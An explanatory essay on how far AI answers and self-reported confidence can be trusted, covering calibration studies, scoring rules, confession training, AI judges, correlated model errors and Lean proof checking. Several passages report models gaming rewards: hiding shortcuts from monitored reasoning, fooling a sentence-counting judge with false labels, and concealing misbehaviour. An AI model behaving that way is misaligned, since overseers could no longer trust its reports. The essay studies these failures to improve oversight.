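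The largest gap comes from a test of forecasts. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. They removed 13 as unsuitable. The model's average forecast for the remaining 87 was 62%, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% for every conjecture.

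The forecasts were still useful for choosing where to start. Their AUROC was 0.71, and the model resolved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. This result is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of which used the same method.

The design probably explains part of the gap. A list of problems that a model thinks it can solve will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated. Predicting whether one will find a proof is also harder than judging a finished one, so the model may be less overconfident about proofs it has already written.

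### How readers take confident wording

Most people never ask a chatbot for its confidence as a percentage, so they have to judge it from the wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable that wording is. They asked five open-weight models, which anyone can download, 142 factual questions and coded whether each answer contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". Three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

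The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge was some evidence that an answer was wrong. The likelihood ratio for an answer being right is 11.1 / 24.7 = 0.45 if it is hedged and 88.9 / 75.3 = 1.18 if it is not. A reader who began with even odds should put the probability that the answer is right at 31% after a hedged answer, but only 54% after an unhedged one. The AUROC of the wording was 0.56, hardly better than chance.

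The models also received a version of each question that left out essential information. For example, "Of which tribe was this chief?" does not identify the chief. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time, and otherwise filled in the missing information themselves and answered. Just over half of these answers were wrong, yet the models hedged the wrong ones about as often as they hedged wrong answers to clear questions (27% and 22%). They mentioned the missing information or stated what they had assumed in only 6% of their answers.

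Sadi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which users relied on whatever confidence a model expressed, but they did not test readers in their own study. If readers generally rely on expressed confidence, they will treat a plain statement as strong evidence even when its ratio is close to 1. The five models are not the strongest available, so the ratios for a current commercial chatbot could be better.

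### Why common scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination to the way developers train and test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying it doesn't know. A developer who adjusts a model to score well on such tests will get one that guesses.

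If a test deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would improve the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the best-known tests to adopt similar penalties. They think extra tests for made-up answers would achieve little while the leaderboards still reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE.

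Some evidence fits this account. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13 points. The confidence figures come from the probabilities the models assigned to each option, not from what the models stated. The result shows that later training harms calibration, but it does not single out test scoring as the cause, because the same training also teaches models to give answers that people like.

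### When the grade affects the reward

Just as a clerk paid more for stating higher confidence would soon claim to be certain of everything, a model may learn to give inaccurate self-reports if they increase its reward, the score that training pushes it to raise.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example that Google came across by accident. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

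Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training. If the model took 100 shortcuts in a period at the start and 126 in a similar period at the end, the number it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training was working.

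This was one small run, and no released model came from it. The explanation is still fairly convincing, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning. Stated confidence carries a similar risk, though it is not the same as written reasoning. If admitting doubt lowers a model's reward, training may remove the admission and leave the error.

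A reward can also favour honest figures. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a scoring rule for confidence to the usual reward for a right answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, which subtracts the Brier score:

reward = result − (stated confidence − result)²

A model with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 on average if its stated confidence is 90%, and 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49 if its stated confidence is 70%. Stating the true probability always gives the highest average score. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging the reward over all the confidence thresholds that hypothetical readers might set for accepting an answer.

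Some formulas that seem to reward honesty can be gamed. Suppose the penalty is instead the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. On a question where it has a 50% chance of being right, a model that states 50% earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. If it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0%, it earns 0, so the formula would reward deliberate mistakes on hard questions. With the Brier version, a deliberate mistake also earns 0, but an honest attempt earns 0.25 on average, so the model gains more by trying. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models learn to game some confidence rewards on practical datasets.

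### Rewarding candid self-reports

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) keeps the self-report out of the main reward. After answering, the model writes a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed and whether it followed them. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, so an admission cannot reduce the reward for the answer.

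In one experiment, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The AI judge counted badly, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge accepted them. The same weak judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why the judge's weakness did less harm there. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge, so tricking the judge earns more reward on average. The model would also have a 50% chance of tricking the judge of its confession. But it can easily show how it cheated, and a judge can easily verify that. As long as an honest confession convinces the judge more than half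 the time, confessing honestly earns more reward on average than trying to trick the judge again.

On tests that OpenAI designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That means it hid about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half of the cases, but 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. In 11 of 12 evaluations, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved, so it could still have hidden up to half of its misbehaviour in each of those.

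Most of the misses came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. This limits how much confessions can help with a factual claim, because a model can report a shortcut it knows it took but not a date it doesn't realize is wrong. Barak and colleagues also note that a model might answer honestly when asked about a problem but not mention one that nobody asked about. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

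### Checking an answer against documents

An outside check can catch mistakes that the system itself doesn't detect. Sánchez argues that every claim an AI agent makes should come with a "receipt", a link to the document that supports it. A person who has to sign a report can open the document before signing, but can't inspect a stated confidence of 98%.

Each statement needs its own supporting evidence. Sánchez describes an incident in which Fable 5 combined accurate figures with invented explanations, so a checker who looked up only the figures would have passed the whole answer.

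Finding the right document is part of the difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 85% of the questions correctly when the folder held only the relevant documents, but 68% when it also held irrelevant ones. The checker has to search the same folder, because a citation makes it easy to see whether the cited page supports the claim, but not whether a later page replaces it.

A receipt also can't show that the document is true. An answer that correctly quoted a fabricated opinion poll would pass this check, so the document still needs its own grade.

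Outside graders make mistakes too. Sánchez marked answers with a program that searched for the expected text, and an audit found that several of the study's conclusions depended on how the program searched. Two of the 41 questions conflicted with their source documents.

Human graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, two raters agreed on 92.5% of the answers that both checked for correctness. But both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, when the rules called for a separate category. A later audit changed 247 labels.

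### AI judges

People can't check millions of answers, so developers often use a second AI system as the judge. The main risk, as the sentence-counting experiment shows, is that a model can learn to give answers the judge rates highly instead of correct ones.

Judges can also be biased towards confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite 2025 research in which the reward models used in training often favoured confident responses, whether or not they were correct. A judge with this bias would give its highest grades to the plain, unhedged style that Sadi and colleagues found uninformative.

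A model is a particularly poor judge of its own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models how likely an answer to a question was to be right, presenting the answer sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as the user's. When the models gave percentages, they were on average 18 points more confident in answers presented as their own.

Asking about an answer as if the user had written it is therefore an easy improvement, but it may help less than the study suggests. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, three of which were wrong, so anything that made the models more doubtful would have improved their calibration. When most of the answers are right, the same doubt could make calibration worse.

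Changing the label also doesn't change what the model knows. If it has learned the wrong date, it will probably accept that date from the user as well. To catch that error, the judge has to be a system that makes different mistakes.

### When models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs of them often chose the same wrong answer, and that accurate models did so more than weak ones. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

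Newer tests seem to show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the 15 models had erred independently, a majority would have been right on about 95% of questions even if each model had been right on only 70%.

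Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, and they agree on an answer. The table shows how likely that answer is to be right.

| How the models' errors are related | Chance that the agreed answer is right |
|---|---|
| Independent, and spread evenly over the wrong options | 98% |
| When one is wrong, the other is wrong half the time, and 87% of these shared errors match | 89% |
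| The second model always repeats the first | 80% |

In the middle case, the second model's agreement removes a little under half of the errors, whereas it would remove nine tenths if the two models were independent. This is another form of circular reporting, but it can happen without either model having access to the other's answer, because both may have learned the same mistake from the same web page.

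Some of the answers counted as shared errors may be correct. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same one of nine wrong answers. The models may share a misconception or the answer key may be wrong, and agreement alone isn't enough to tell which.

Disagreement between models is more useful. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one model gave the right answer. A vote can't identify that model, but when two models disagree, a person knows that at least one is wrong and that the question needs checking.

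### Proof checking

In mathematics, a grader can sometimes ignore the source. The programming language Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from stated assumptions by fixed rules. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from those assumptions, whether a mathematician, a chatbot or a known liar wrote it.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had no public track record, so NATO's rules would have given all 722 a reliability grade of F. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Readers could therefore verify the formal proofs in about 325 papers without deciding how far to trust the model.

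The others needed human readers or further formal work. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that the company withdrew three over a sign error. Neither the withdrawals nor the checked proofs establish whether the unchecked proofs are correct. A single reliability letter for the model would have had to average over all 722 manuscripts.

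Lean checks a proof of the formal statement, which may not be what the author meant to prove. Khaitan and colleagues had two such cases in their study of conjectures. In one, their wording allowed a quantity to be zero, which made the problem's main condition empty. The model correctly answered the question as written but not the intended one, so they excluded the problem.

They also had to assume some geometric facts in the Lean files because Lean's mathematics library did not yet cover them. For those problems, the proof check shows that the conclusion follows if the assumptions hold, so a reader can concentrate on a short list of assumptions.

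Khaitan and colleagues used AI judges to compare the formal statements with the originals. One model translated the Lean statement back into plain English, with instructions not to repair anything, and another compared the translation with the original. The process caught two errors in earlier drafts, including a missing part of a conclusion. This is a much narrower task than judging a long proof, though two models could still misread a statement in the same way.

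Proof checking is no help with most intelligence. Nobody can prove in Lean that two patrol boats docked on Tuesday.

### Language models as Admiralty graders

No one appears to have published a test of language models assigning Admiralty grades. Icard's logic combines a letter and a number that an officer has already chosen, so it doesn't show whether a model could choose them.

Researchers could test whether a model keeps the two grades apart by giving it the same report from a good source and from a poor one, as in the experiment suggested earlier for officers. They could also make the source sound more certain, since there is evidence that AI judges favour confident wording. The test would cost little to run, and unlike officers, the model could grade thousands of versions without remembering the earlier ones.

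As with officers, a good result would still need to be checked against what later proved true. Several copies of one model would not count as several graders, because they would share most of their errors.

### A record for one answer

Suppose an analyst asks an AI system when the port authority reopened the northern channel. The system searches 300 port notices and answers "12 May", with a stated confidence of 90%. In an earlier test, the system gave 100 answers to questions of this kind, and 59 were right. It stated 90% confidence in 60 of those answers, and 42 of the 60 were right.

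| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The port authority reopened the northern channel on 12 May |
| System grade | Version 4.1 with search, tested in October: 59 of 100 answers right; it declined 12 other questions |
| Self-report | 90%; right 42 times out of 60 at this level |
| Outside check | A clerk at headquarters read the cited notice, which gives 12 May |
| What the checker saw | The claim and the notice, but not the stated confidence |
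| Grade of the document | B: the authority's notices are usually accurate |
| Not checked | Whether a later notice changed the date; whether any ship used the channel that day |

The analyst should start from 70% (42 out of 60) rather than the stated 90%. The analyst should not also factor in the 59%, because the 60 answers come from the same test. If the system had stated no confidence, the starting point would be 59%.

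The outside check is new evidence. Suppose this kind of check confirms 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 9.5:

7/3 × 9.5 = 22, a probability of about 96%

If the checker had been another copy of the same model, it might have confirmed 80% of the wrong answers as well. The ratio would be about 1.2, and the probability would rise only from 70% to 73%, so the record should name the checker.

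Separate fields also make the record easier to correct. When version 4.2 replaces version 4.1, the company will need new tests for future answers, but the clerk's check of this answer remains valid. If the port authority admits that it printed the wrong date, the analyst has to withdraw the claim and may lower the grade of the authority's notices. The system quoted the notice correctly, so its record for reading documents should stay the same.
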